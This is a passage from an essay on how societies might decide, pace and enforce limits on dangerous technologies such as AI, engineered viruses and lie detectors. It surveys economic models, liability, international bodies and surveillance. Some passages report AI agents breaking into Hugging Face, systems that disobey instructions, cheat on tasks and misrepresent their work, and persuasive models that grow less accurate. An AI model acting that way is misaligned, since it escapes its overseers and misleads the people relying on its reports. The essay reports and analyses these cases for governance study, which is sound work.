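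The model leaves out several things that matter after an intelligence explosion. It has no rival countries, so waiting 40 years carries no risk of losing a war. Some sectors can switch back after a disaster, but nobody would be left to learn from a catastrophe that killed everyone. In the model, a year without disaster is equally strong evidence of safety however weak the technology still is, although a danger might appear only once the technology becomes powerful. Acemoglu and Lensman also ignore risk aversion. Jones's result that richer people may put more value on survival would be a further reason for caution.

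The model also requires the new technology to grow more slowly than the discount rate. Ten times the usual growth in productivity would be 12.5% a year, far above the 4% discount rate, so we can't use the model to work out how long adoption should take in a technology explosion. It also assumes that the technology keeps improving while nobody uses it, so it may understate what is lost by waiting.

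Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn about the danger just as time passes. But some harms appear only when many people use a technology. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model both ways of learning. Wider use reveals more but may spread a dangerous technology irreversibly, while waiting delays the benefits. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an *adaptive speed limit*, a cap on how far a firm may scale up a technology in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. For example, a regulator might permit 1,000 lie-detector tests in the first year and, if few results were wrong, 10,000 in the second.

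They assume that the firm knows at least as much as the regulator and is more willing than society to take risks, because it gains more from success or suffers less from failure. If such a firm goes slower than the limit allows, it has probably seen a reason for caution, and society should welcome the slower pace. The regulator therefore only needs to stop the firm from going too fast. In the model, the speed limit gives the best guarantee against the worst case, and the regulator never has a reason to abandon it later. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), an earlier paper by the same two economists, similarly recommends a fixed tax on risky research combined with a strict limit on experiments.

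Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be. They also think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had taught people a lot without causing significant harm. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. And even if more powerful systems had caused no significant harm, that wouldn't prove that the risk of building them was worth taking.

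### Precaution, cost-benefit analysis and liability

Governments rarely solve equations like these before deciding. One alternative is the *precautionary principle*. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Few people object to this version. A stronger one forbids a technology until its developers show that it is safe.

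The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids everything, including its own bans, since a ban also creates risks. Its defenders can reply that it should apply only to irreversible catastrophes, and only when the benefits at stake are much smaller. Mirror life fits this description well, but missile defence doesn't, because either choice could lead to catastrophe. Building it may tempt a country to strike first, while refusing to build it leaves cities exposed to nuclear attack, so the principle doesn't help in choosing between them.

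*Cost-benefit analysis* adds up the expected gains and losses, as in the example of the five-year test. The main objection is that nobody knows the probabilities. In the example, the better choice changes when the chance of danger reaches about 1 in 226, and no expert can reliably tell a chance of 1 in 100 from one of 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented invention. Someone who wants a particular answer can also pick the estimate that produces it.

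But any other rule also involves a guess about the odds, usually one that nobody writes down for others to dispute. In many cases, one option is also so much better than the other that a rough estimate would be enough. At a 2% chance of danger, for example, waiting is worth more than four times as much as going ahead.

A government could instead permit inventions by default and make whoever causes harm pay for it. Officials then don't need to predict the harm, and people who know the technology well have a reason to be careful. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) finds that in many scenarios, rules that apply after harm occurs, particularly liability, do better than restrictions in advance. It also finds that the best approach depends on the size of the potential harm relative to the benefits.

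In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, favours liability partly because it doesn't depend on the details of today's technology. He contrasts it with SB 1047, a failed Californian bill that would have covered AI models costing over $100 million to train. Soon afterwards, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for about $6 million. Buterin would put much of the liability on users, because they decide what an AI system does.

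But nobody could pay for a catastrophe. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion owns the technology in the example and collects all its benefits. Bankruptcy limits what the company can lose, so its expected payment is $10 billion instead of $100 billion. Going ahead at once is worth $237.5 billion to the company and waiting is worth $203 billion, so it goes ahead even though society would be better off waiting.

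Buterin replies that most customers of AI companies are large enough to be worth suing, and that courts could also hold developers and companies that offer AI services responsible. He suggests extending liability to the owners of any equipment an AI system takes over, so that they secure it better. This would make more people who can pay liable, but they could not pay $10 trillion. He also admits that liability does little about armies, which he considers the most likely source of an AI disaster. Liability is much better suited to harms that a company can afford to compensate, such as a faulty lie detector that causes people to lose their jobs.

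### Building the protection first

*Differential technological development* is a strategy for changing the order in which technologies arrive, whereas the rules above are used to judge one technology at a time. Bostrom proposes slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers. This could help even if people eventually invent every possible technology, because a vaccine that arrives before a virus is far more useful than one that arrives five years after.

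The general idea is old. Sandberg mentions the Mohists, a school of thinkers in China's Warring States era who spread knowledge of defensive warfare to make attacks impractical. In a 2022 paper, Jonas Sandbrink, Sandberg and colleagues describe technologies that reduce risk by defending people, making a risky technology safer, or replacing it, as low-emission energy does.

Bostrom would therefore avoid working on laser enrichment of uranium, because a smaller process that uses less energy would make bombs easier to build, and slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly make up for that. He would hesitate to speed up the development of machines that make DNA. But he would encourage better monitoring of disease outbreaks and better ways to find secret weapons programmes.

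Pandemics are the clearest case for putting protection first. *Far-UVC*, ultraviolet light with a wavelength of around 222 nanometres, damages microbes but barely gets through the outer layer of human skin, so lamps could in principle disinfect the air while people are in the room. Ewan Eadie and colleagues tested it in a room-sized chamber in 2022 and found that it reduced airborne bacteria by about 98%. Researchers still need more evidence on long-term safety, and the lamps produce some ozone.

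Unlike a vaccine, the lamps don't have to match a particular virus, so a city could install them before anyone knows what the threat is. Suppose each infected person infects three others, and the lamps prevent 80% of infections wherever they are installed. To stop the epidemic on their own, they would have to cover the places where 83% of infections happen. If masks and filtered air had already halved transmission, 42% would be enough. Covering that many buildings would take years, so a city that started after an attack would be too late.

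Early detection also depends on equipment installed in advance. Laboratories can sequence the genetic material in sewage and look for anything growing quickly, including viruses nobody has seen before. If infections double every three days, an outbreak found three weeks earlier is 128 times smaller.

This approach has limits. Bostrom says that it can't solve a long-lasting danger if protection is much harder to build than the weapon, which may be true of nuclear bombs. Sandbrink and colleagues add that someone has to foresee what a technology will do and be able to affect when it arrives. They find that both are sometimes possible. The first version of their paper called the idea a principle, while the revision calls it a consideration and one way of finding options. The change seems wise, since slowing a dangerous technology can also slow the protection against it. For example, the same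 advances in biology may help one person design a virus and another detect it.

Buterin calls his version *defensive acceleration*, or d/acc. He wants to speed up technologies that favour defence without giving more power to central authorities, because they may cause the disaster themselves. He imagines a pandemic in 2042 that could have been five times worse than Covid. It fades within two months because buildings filter their air and 60% of people wear masks or stay at home when cheap testers detect the virus. He opposes a general slowdown because it would delay large benefits and let whoever cheated get ahead, although he counts the limits on nuclear weapons as a success so far.

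The objection Buterin found most compelling is that there may not be enough time. If AI matches people within three years and becomes superintelligent three years later, nobody will have rebuilt the world's ventilation by then. His first answer is liability. If that proved insufficient, he would want a way to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies renewed their permission every week, and the bodies could only renew it for all chips or none. This would buy time without favouring one country, but it would give those three bodies enormous power, which is the kind of arrangement d/acc was supposed to avoid.

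### A ceiling on the speed of progress

In his list for Forethought, Finnveden raises the idea of capping economic growth at about five times the 2023 rate. With such a cap, no one would have to decide which inventions are dangerous. World output grew by about 3% in 2023, so the cap would be around 15%, and output could still double every five years. China grew by about 10% a year in its fastest decades, so the cap would restrict very little that any large country has done before.

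A ceiling protects against surprises because nobody has to predict the next dangerous invention. Even so, if a treaty took as long as the Chemical Weapons Convention, technology would advance in that time as much as it would have in 85 years at the old pace.

However, growth is a poor measure of danger. A laboratory that created a mirror bacterium would add almost nothing to world output, while a boom in cheap housing could exceed the growth limit without endangering anyone. The limit would also slow development of both the lamps and the viruses. Inspectors would struggle to measure the pace of invention. Finnveden says the limit would work best if countries could verify that they were all slowing down.

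Deciding technology by technology keeps more of the benefits but works only for dangers that someone has noticed. Countries could combine the two approaches, with a loose overall ceiling to limit the number of decisions each year and stricter speed limits for particular technologies such as pathogen design. If they could agree on only one, limits on a few dangerous technologies would probably be easier to define and check, and people would lose less if the limits turned out to be unnecessary.

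*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests three less direct ways to slow the period of fastest change. In one, a country or alliance builds a large lead over its rivals, then uses it to slow down during that period. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that rivals might even agree to this if the leader credibly promised to share the benefits. The leader has reason to share, because a guaranteed 80% of an enormous economy is better for it than an 80% chance of all of it. But a country with a six-month lead can slow down by only six months before its rivals catch up, and building a bigger lead means going faster now.

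They also suggest rules that would be useful even if no intelligence explosion happened, such as compulsory safety tests before a company releases an AI model. This seems like the best of the three for that reason. The rules would probably need international agreement, since otherwise they might just help whichever countries refused to adopt them.

Their most surprising idea is to start the intelligence explosion earlier. If developers used up some of the possible software improvements now, fewer would be left for a sudden burst later. Suppose software can improve 1,000-fold before it reaches its limits, and each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, which is the average estimate for AI research. If a tenfold improvement had already happened before the explosion began, the fastest doubling would take about two and a half times as long. Progress would be slower at its peak, but the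 world would have less time to prepare for it. If a country needed eight years to install far-UVC lamps in most public buildings, starting the explosion two years earlier would leave it only six.

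## Who could make these decisions?

A speed limit or a five-year test works only if somebody has the power to impose it. The candidates range from a single AI company to a world government. We can compare them by whom they represent, how fast they can act, whom they can bind and who can overrule them. These criteria conflict, because consulting more people takes longer, and a body that can bind everyone leaves nobody outside it to correct its mistakes.

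| Candidate | Represents | Speed | Can bind | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National government | Its citizens, at best | Days by order, often years by law | People and companies on its territory | Courts, legislature, voters |
| AI company | Its owners | Hours or days | Its own customers | Its government |
| United States and China together | About a fifth of humanity | Weeks for a promise, years for a treaty | Each other, and other countries through the supply of chips | Either one, by walking out |
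| International authority | Its member governments | Months or years to set up, then faster | Its members | Great powers, by vetoing or leaving |
| Constitutional convention | The world's population, if the choice of delegates is fair | A year or more | Nobody, unless governments accept the result | Any government that ignores it |
| World government | Everyone, or only the winner | Fast once it exists | Everyone | Nobody outside it |
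| AI system | Whoever trained it | Minutes | Whoever has agreed to obey it | Whoever can retrain it |

### Governments and companies

National governments make nearly all of today's binding rules about technology. Passing a law usually takes months or years, but a president or minister can act within days, as the American government did with its export controls on Fable 5. Courts, legislatures and voters can later undo these decisions. The main weakness is that a government's authority mostly stops at its borders. A country could ban mirror bacteria and still lose its crops to some that escaped from a foreign laboratory.

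AI companies also make such decisions when they train their models to refuse certain requests. A company whose model won't help design viruses has set a purpose-based rule for all its customers without a legislative vote. Today, customers can often do the work without the model. But if AI did most research, people working without it would take far too long. A refusal by every capable model would then come close to relinquishment, though a single company could end this by agreeing to help.

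It isn't settled whether a company or its government makes the final decision. *The US Is Fighting for Control of AI* (Pyzyk, 2026) describes how Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted access to its models. The Trump administration then labeled the company a supply chain risk, and the dispute went to court. Pyzyk points out that the government built the early internet but played no meaningful part in building today's leading AI systems, and that the companies can do without its contracts. A government can still overrule a company by law, but it may be reluctant to do so when it wants the company's product for its own military.

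The heads of AI companies have also proposed how the government should regulate their companies. According to Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Outsiders would test every model above a certain computing threshold for four risks (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research), and the government could block a release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers a body funded by the industry, like the one that supervises American stockbrokers.

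These proposals would give the public more protection than a company's own judgement. However, Lee warns in *Why the U.S. and China can't hit the brakes on AI* that market leaders may also want rules that stop latecomers from catching up. The four tests cover only the dangers of AI models themselves. A model that designed a nearly perfect lie detector could pass all four, but somebody would still have to decide whether employers may use the detector.

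### The White House accord

At the end of September 2026, President Trump signed an accord on "super intelligence", his administration's preferred term for AI, with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Trump called it morally binding, according to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026). The companies promised to work with independent auditors, set up internal teams to monitor what their AI systems can do, and form an independent committee to oversee those teams.

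On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the federal government's work. The Director of National Intelligence leads it, and Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Trump said its task was to keep America ahead in superintelligence, so the officials who might have to restrain the companies are also responsible for keeping them ahead.

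The force met the six companies on 3 December and agreed on some dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company forms its internal team, hires an outside auditor and announces how its controls will work.
- By 31 January 2027, each has minimum standards for those controls.
- By the same day, each "will aim to" have a board committee meet to review its compliance.

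The accord went from signature to minimum standards in four months, while governments needed seventeen years for the Chemical Weapons Convention. It was faster partly because it requires so little. Each company hires and pays its own auditor, and the committee belongs to the company's board. A company that ignored the accord would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, but it wouldn't break any law. The accord doesn't bind companies that didn't sign it, and no Chinese company signed.

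The accord also hardly addresses decisions about how models are used. CNA reports that the controls should check, for example, that models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways. Such checks would help prevent another break-in like the one at Hugging Face, but would set few limits on what a customer may do with a model that behaves as intended.

### Washington and Beijing

An agreement between the United States and China would cover nearly all the leading AI companies. In late September, the two countries announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Before travelling to China that month, Treasury Secretary Bessent said the two sides wanted to prevent misunderstandings, share ways of testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and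 warn each other of serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). China's state news agency, Xinhua, gave a more general account, reporting that Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control (quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

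VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. Neither side has said publicly what counts as a major operation or as involvement. Involvement could, for example, mean an officer approving a machine's target list in ten seconds. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

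The two countries continued to compete. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the leaders expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. By early December, the dialogue had produced a list of aims and one unwritten understanding about armies, but it had not addressed which new technologies either country would forgo.

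Lee sees the difficulty as a prisoner's dilemma, like the race between two laboratories that skip their safety tests. He still sees some hope because China's government cares about social stability as much as about catching up, and would not tolerate AI that hacked its institutions. This gives the government a reason to control AI at home whatever the United States does. That reason applies less to missile defence or surveillance, which would make the government feel safer.

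Some people think the two countries could agree on much more. In July 2026, over a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that a deal needs no futuristic technology, because both countries could give auditors full access to their major AI companies.

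Even a good agreement between the two powers would leave out about four-fifths of humanity. Other countries could accept having no say in a ban on engineered viruses, because the ban would protect everyone. They would have much more reason to object if the two powers divided up outer space or reserved the best medicines for themselves.

### The atomic plans of 1946

The most ambitious attempt so far to put a dangerous technology under one international body began in January 1946, five months after Hiroshima. The US Secretary of State asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out how the world could control atomic energy. The committee relied on five consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public power company. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, was the only nuclear physicist among them. They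 finished the *Acheson–Lilienthal report* in March.

The consultants first considered letting each country run its own atomic industry if it promised not to build bombs and admitted inspectors. They rejected this because a power programme and a bomb programme need the same mines and most of the same plants. Inspectors would have to find a small diversion inside a large legal industry, and every country would suspect the others of cheating. The inspectors would also have to know as much as the people they were watching, and the consultants doubted that first-rate scientists would want to spend their careers as inspectors.

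The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946 divided atomic work into dangerous and safe activities. An activity was dangerous if it helped to solve one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, turning it into enough uranium-235 or plutonium, and building a weapon from that. The report proposed that a new international body, the Atomic Development Authority, take over all the dangerous work. The Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium, own the plants that made bomb material, and be the only body allowed to study atomic explosives.

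Countries and companies could carry on with the safe activities under lighter supervision. These included using radioactive substances in medicine and research, running small research reactors, and generating power with "denatured" fuel, which the authority would mix with other forms of the same element to make it hard to turn into a bomb.

This division made violations much easier to recognise. Under an ordinary inspection treaty, an inspector who found a uranium plant would have to work out what it was for, whereas the Acheson–Lilienthal plan would make any such plant outside the authority's control a violation, whatever its owner intended. The authority would also develop atomic power, so it could offer scientists interesting work and keep up with new discoveries.

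The consultants also planned for the possibility that a country would seize the authority's plants on its territory. They wanted to spread the plants around the world, so that other countries would have plants of their own to fall back on. A seizure would be obvious, and the country would still need time to make bombs.

The plan relied partly on denaturing nuclear fuel to make it hard to use in bombs, which offered less protection than it seemed to. Enriching uranium for power stations already takes most of the work needed to enrich it for bombs, and there is no reliable way to denature plutonium. Companies now rely on a similar idea when they release filtered AI models to the public.

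President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch kept the plan's proposed international authority, though he thought it could control mines without necessarily owning them. His biggest changes were to add swift and certain penalties for violators and to have the permanent members of the Security Council give up their veto in such cases. Acheson thought these changes would make Soviet agreement less likely and add nothing useful, since punishing a great power would mean war whatever the treaty said.

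Baruch presented his plan on 14 June 1946. Five days later, Andrei Gromyko made the Soviet counterproposal, which kept the veto. Countries would ban atomic weapons, destroy all existing ones within three months, and then discuss controls. Under the American plan, the United States would keep its bombs until the controls worked, so each government was asking the other to take the risk first. In July, while the talks continued, the United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll.

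On 30 December, the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it, and the talks produced no agreement. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

An agreement was hard to reach mainly because the United States already had the bomb and the Soviet Union was determined to get it, so Baruch does not deserve all the blame. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, and he was unlikely to let foreigners run Soviet mines, with or without a veto. The US Senate might also have refused to hand American plants to an international body.

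The plan would also be hard to copy for most new inventions. Every way of making an atomic bomb required uranium or thorium, which come from a limited number of mines. Lie detectors don't depend on any such material, and the equipment for making dangerous viruses is also used to make vaccines. AI development is perhaps the closest match, because training a leading model takes huge numbers of advanced chips.

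The negotiators had about four years between Hiroshima and the first Soviet test. If everything except diplomacy had moved ten times faster, they would have had five months, about the time between the appointment of Acheson's committee and Baruch's speech.

### An atomic agency for AI

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began work in 1957, is much closer to the arrangement that Lilienthal's consultants rejected. Countries own their plants and the agency inspects them. In spring 2023, three of OpenAI's founders proposed a similar agency for superintelligence, and the UN Secretary-General supported the idea. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that enthusiasm for a single body had faded in less than a year because the problems and the actors were too varied and relations between the great powers were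 too poor. It predicted a *regime complex* instead, a set of overlapping institutions that each handle part of the subject.

*The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, adds that inspectors can't examine a model the way they examine a reactor, and that AI depends on data, algorithms, chips and people spread around the world. Within a year of the United States restricting chip sales, a Chinese manufacturer was making advanced chips for Huawei phones.

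Overlapping institutions already exist, and their record is mixed. Perfil's *El lastre geopolítico de la gobernanza de la IA* (2026), an article by someone who helped create several of them, reviews the main ones. The Global Partnership on AI has 46 member countries, but newcomers must endorse principles they may have had no part in writing. UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific body, has the widest membership but has had little power to bind its members. All 194 adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, then carried it out unevenly.

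China has proposed its own alternative, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which has 38 member countries. According to Perfil, it mainly aims to help developing countries use AI. The World Internet Conference's report *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), which had contributors from Chinese companies and from universities in several countries, recommends putting the United Nations at the centre. That would give poorer countries more of a say. But each of the 193 UN members has one vote in the General Assembly, so countries with less than 5% of the world's people could form a majority.

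*Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) describes the UN meetings of September 2026, where 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, wants every country to act without waiting for such a scheme, by licensing AI systems and shutting out companies that can't meet basic safety requirements.

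Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr want countries to make these decisions together. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises their argument that India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU could make access to their combined markets depend on tests and independent audits. More than 30 political leaders have backed a call for an international AI agency. Palacio (2026), in *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, warns that an international framework will lack legitimacy if it looks like a European project, an American instrument or an alliance against China. The middle powers' plan risks looking like a European project, since the EU has the most experience of regulating AI companies and would probably write much of the text.

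### Trager's standards body

In *Foreign Affairs*, Trager (2026) proposed a body that he thinks governments could set up within months. His main model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which fights money laundering. The G7 countries created it in 1989 without a treaty, through a short paragraph in a summit declaration. It checks whether each country's laws and regulators are good enough, without inspecting banks itself, and puts countries that fail on a grey or black list. Banks then avoid the listed countries, because a mistake there could cost them billions in fines. About 200 countries and territories have promised to follow its standards.

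Trager's AI body would work in a similar way. Member governments would agree on safety standards and write them into national law. A standard might forbid models that pose serious biological risks, require outside safety tests, or allow AI to develop its own successors only under strict supervision. The body would certify countries that met the standards, and members would trade AI technology only with those countries. The Netherlands could refuse to sell its chipmaking machines to an uncertified country, and South Korea could withhold memory chips. The body would monitor compliance using data from companies that supply computing power and information shared directly by leading developers.

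This proposal is quicker and less intrusive than an atomic agency. It may also keep up with new inventions, since the FATF adopted rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the 11 September 2001 attacks. The trade rule gives members a reason to comply without an army or court.

A standards body might work well for the other 190 countries but have little power over the United States and China, the two that matter most. Trager thinks both would probably join if their trading partners did, but the history of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) gives some reason for doubt. In 2016, the FATF rated the United States non-compliant on its rules for finding out who really owns a company, yet it never put the country on its grey list or blacklist. Few governments would cut themselves off from the largest supplier of AI over a technical breach.

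The body could also check a country's laws much more easily than its laboratories, so it would offer little protection against something like mirror life, where one hidden violation could cause a catastrophe.

### A constitutional convention

In his list for Forethought, Finnveden suggests asking people more directly, through a constitutional convention that the world would call once AI reached some agreed level of ability. The convention would decide how to get through the rest of the intelligence explosion and what to do afterwards. About 1,000 delegates would take part, drawn from nations in proportion to population. The first round would last a year, and delegates would use *approval voting*, in which each person votes for every option they find acceptable and the option with the most votes wins.

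Approval voting favours compromise because delegates can vote for every option they find acceptable. Suppose 400 delegates most want to ban a technology, 350 want to sell it freely and 250 want to license it. If each could vote for only one option, the ban would win with 40% of the vote. Under approval voting, if half of the delegates in the first two groups also find licensing acceptable, licensing wins with 625 votes.

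If 1,000 seats were allocated by population, each would represent about 8.2 million people. India would have 178, China 172 and the United States 42. Nearly half of all UN members have fewer than 8.2 million people, so many small countries would have to share a delegate. Allocating seats by population is fairer to individuals than giving each country one vote, but the United States, which has most of the leading AI companies, would have about 4% of the votes and would probably refuse to be bound or to attend.

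The method of choosing delegates matters even more. Finnveden describes delegates chosen partly at random, as in a citizens' assembly, and partly by governments, as in ordinary diplomacy. A random sample of 1,000 people would reflect world opinion to within about three percentage points. But V-Dem, a Swedish research institute, estimated that 72% of people lived in autocracies in 2024, counting India as an autocracy. If governments picked the 1,000 delegates in proportion to population, autocracies would pick about 720 of them.

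Randomly selected assemblies have handled divisive questions before. Ireland chose 99 citizens at random to discuss abortion and other subjects, and they recommended allowing abortion. In May 2018, about a year and a half after the assembly first met, voters agreed by two to one in a referendum. That vote made the result legitimate to people outside the assembly. A world convention's recommendations would not be put to a similar vote unless governments organised one.

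The American convention of 1787 is a better precedent for speed. Fifty-five delegates wrote a constitution in under four months, and nine months later it had the nine state ratifications it needed to take effect. Rhode Island, which had sent no delegates, joined only in 1790, after the Senate voted to cut off trade with it. Holdouts from a convention today might need similar pressure, which Trager's trade rule could supply.

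A year would be a very long time during an intelligence explosion. On the average estimates for AI research, software would improve about 13-fold during the first round, then double five more times within roughly the next five months. The delegates would have spent their year discussing systems that were already out of date, and would have even less time for a second round.

Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare their responses early and activate them when the evidence appears. A convention could do the same by meeting before the explosion begins. The delegates would then have plenty of time but know less about the technologies, and governments would feel less urgency about accepting the result.

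### World government by force or by consent

A world government could settle these questions for everyone, and Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis gives one reason to want one. A single country could impose such a government if it became strong enough. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. Rivals who foresaw this might threaten or attack that state first.

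The United States had something like this opportunity between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had atomic bombs. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that it should push the Soviet Union into accepting international control, by threatening war if necessary. The American government didn't do so. But it had few bombs at first, and its public was tired of war. A government with a much larger lead might decide differently.

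A dominant power could act quickly and impose its decisions on everyone. But it would represent its own interests, and nobody could overrule it if it chose badly or abused its position. A mistake about which technologies to allow could then become permanent.

Finnveden's "no first strike" norm is meant to prevent this. A company or country that started an intelligence explosion alone would be gravely violating international norms. It could start one only if somebody else already had, or if most other nations agreed that it was in everyone's interest. But nobody may be able to tell when an explosion has started. The share of AI research that AI systems do rises gradually, and Chan and colleagues note that much of this could happen inside companies without outsiders knowing. A government that wanted to go ahead could therefore claim that its rival had already started one.

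World government by consent would be much safer but far slower. European countries began pooling their coal and steel industries in 1951 and did not share a currency until 1999. Countries could start by giving a world body power over only a few technologies, as the Acheson–Lilienthal plan would have done for atomic energy. They would keep control of everything else, including taxes and policing.

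A leading country could also make promises in advance. Finnveden suggests that the US Congress pass a law promising never to use powerful AI to violate other countries' sovereignty, by force or superhuman persuasion, and perhaps promising those countries a say in decisions. He calls such promises "dubiously enforceable", since a later Congress could repeal the law, but he thinks they would make the US somewhat more likely to act as promised.

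### Leaving the decisions to superintelligence

All of these plans might be a waste of effort if aligned superintelligence arrives, because it could presumably design better institutions than people could, and much faster. On this view, people should concentrate on alignment now and let AI work out the rest.

As MacAskill and Moorhouse argue, leaving decisions to a superintelligence works only for questions that can wait. AI that can help design a virus may arrive before AI that can be trusted to run a country's defences against it, and some opportunities would disappear before the superintelligence could use them.

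Agreements to share power are the clearest example, because rivals can make them most easily before they know who will win. Suppose two countries each have a 50% chance of ending up with all the world's wealth, and each values all of it at 100 and half of it at 90. Racing is worth 50 to each on average and an equal split is worth 90, so both should agree to share. Once one country knows it has won, sharing would lower its result from 100 to 90, and it has no selfish reason to agree. In this example, the leader's incentive to share shrinks as its chance of winning rises, and disappears when that chance reaches 90%.

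The superintelligence could recommend sharing, but the winner would be free to ignore its advice. The 1946 negotiations also began after one side was already ahead.

AI advice may become useful well before superintelligence. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems can sometimes predict better than people which research ideas will succeed. AI has done less well at general forecasting. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported an average error score of 0.081 for the best human forecasters and 0.101 for the best AI model it had tested. On this scale, 0 is perfect and always answering "50%" scores 0.25. The institute expected AI to catch up around the end of 2026 if the trend continued.

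Good scores on ordinary questions would not show that an AI system can judge rare disasters. If it gives an invention a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, officials might want to know that the real chance isn't 1%. They could rule out 1% with reasonable confidence only after about 300 similar inventions had turned out safe, and that test would be too dangerous to run with engineered viruses. They would have to judge the system's reasoning instead, which gets harder as the system gets smarter than they are.

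They might also find the reasoning convincing when it is wrong. In a study published in *Science* in December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 AI models discuss political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. An AI adviser trained to win approval could therefore mislead a regulator even if nobody intended it. Governments could have systems from rival companies check one another's advice for mistakes, although systems trained on similar data may make the same ones.

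Letting AI make the decisions would require much more trust than asking it for advice. Chan and colleagues report that today's systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, and that recent ones are harder to oversee. People also disagree about values, and better predictions would not settle questions such as whether parents should be allowed to make their children more religious.

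A government that handed decisions to AI would have to settle in advance whom the AI should obey. Suppose a parliament bans police lie detectors and the president then orders the AI systems that run the police to use them. Human officers given that order might hesitate or resign. Finnveden wants people to decide explicitly what AI should do when the usual authorities disagree, and to train it accordingly. He also suggests letting opposition parties and foreign allies audit the systems, and preventing any small group from retraining them alone. Without such safeguards, the president could order a technician to retrain the systems to follow presidential orders.

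## How would the decisions be enforced, and what would that cost in freedom?

Inspectors can enforce a ban on enriching uranium by watching a limited number of large plants. If anyone with a laptop and a kitchen could make a weapon that killed millions, inspectors would have to watch almost everyone. Bostrom argues that for some technologies nothing less would work. Threats of punishment don't deter people who are willing to die, a ban on materials is useless if every home already has them, and secrecy fails if other researchers can rediscover the method. The remaining option is *preventive policing*, the capacity to detect and stop a destructive act before it happens.

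### The High-tech Panopticon

To show what this might involve, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and which objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, a human "freedom officer" watches the recording and can question the wearer, send a drone or call the police. People may take the tag off only in places that have their own sensors, such as most buildings and cars. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until an investigation needs them. Bostrom deliberately chose the Orwellian name as a reminder of the ways people could use such a system.

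Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 a person each year, monitoring all 8.2 billion people would cost about $1.15 trillion, less than 1% of world output. The $140 is hypothetical, not an estimate, and the actual cost would depend heavily on how often the AI needs human help. If it sent officers one minute of video per person each month, the world would need about 850,000 full-time officers. At one minute a day, it would need about 26 million. Bostrom thinks the system might still save money overall, because many ordinary crimes would nearly disappear.

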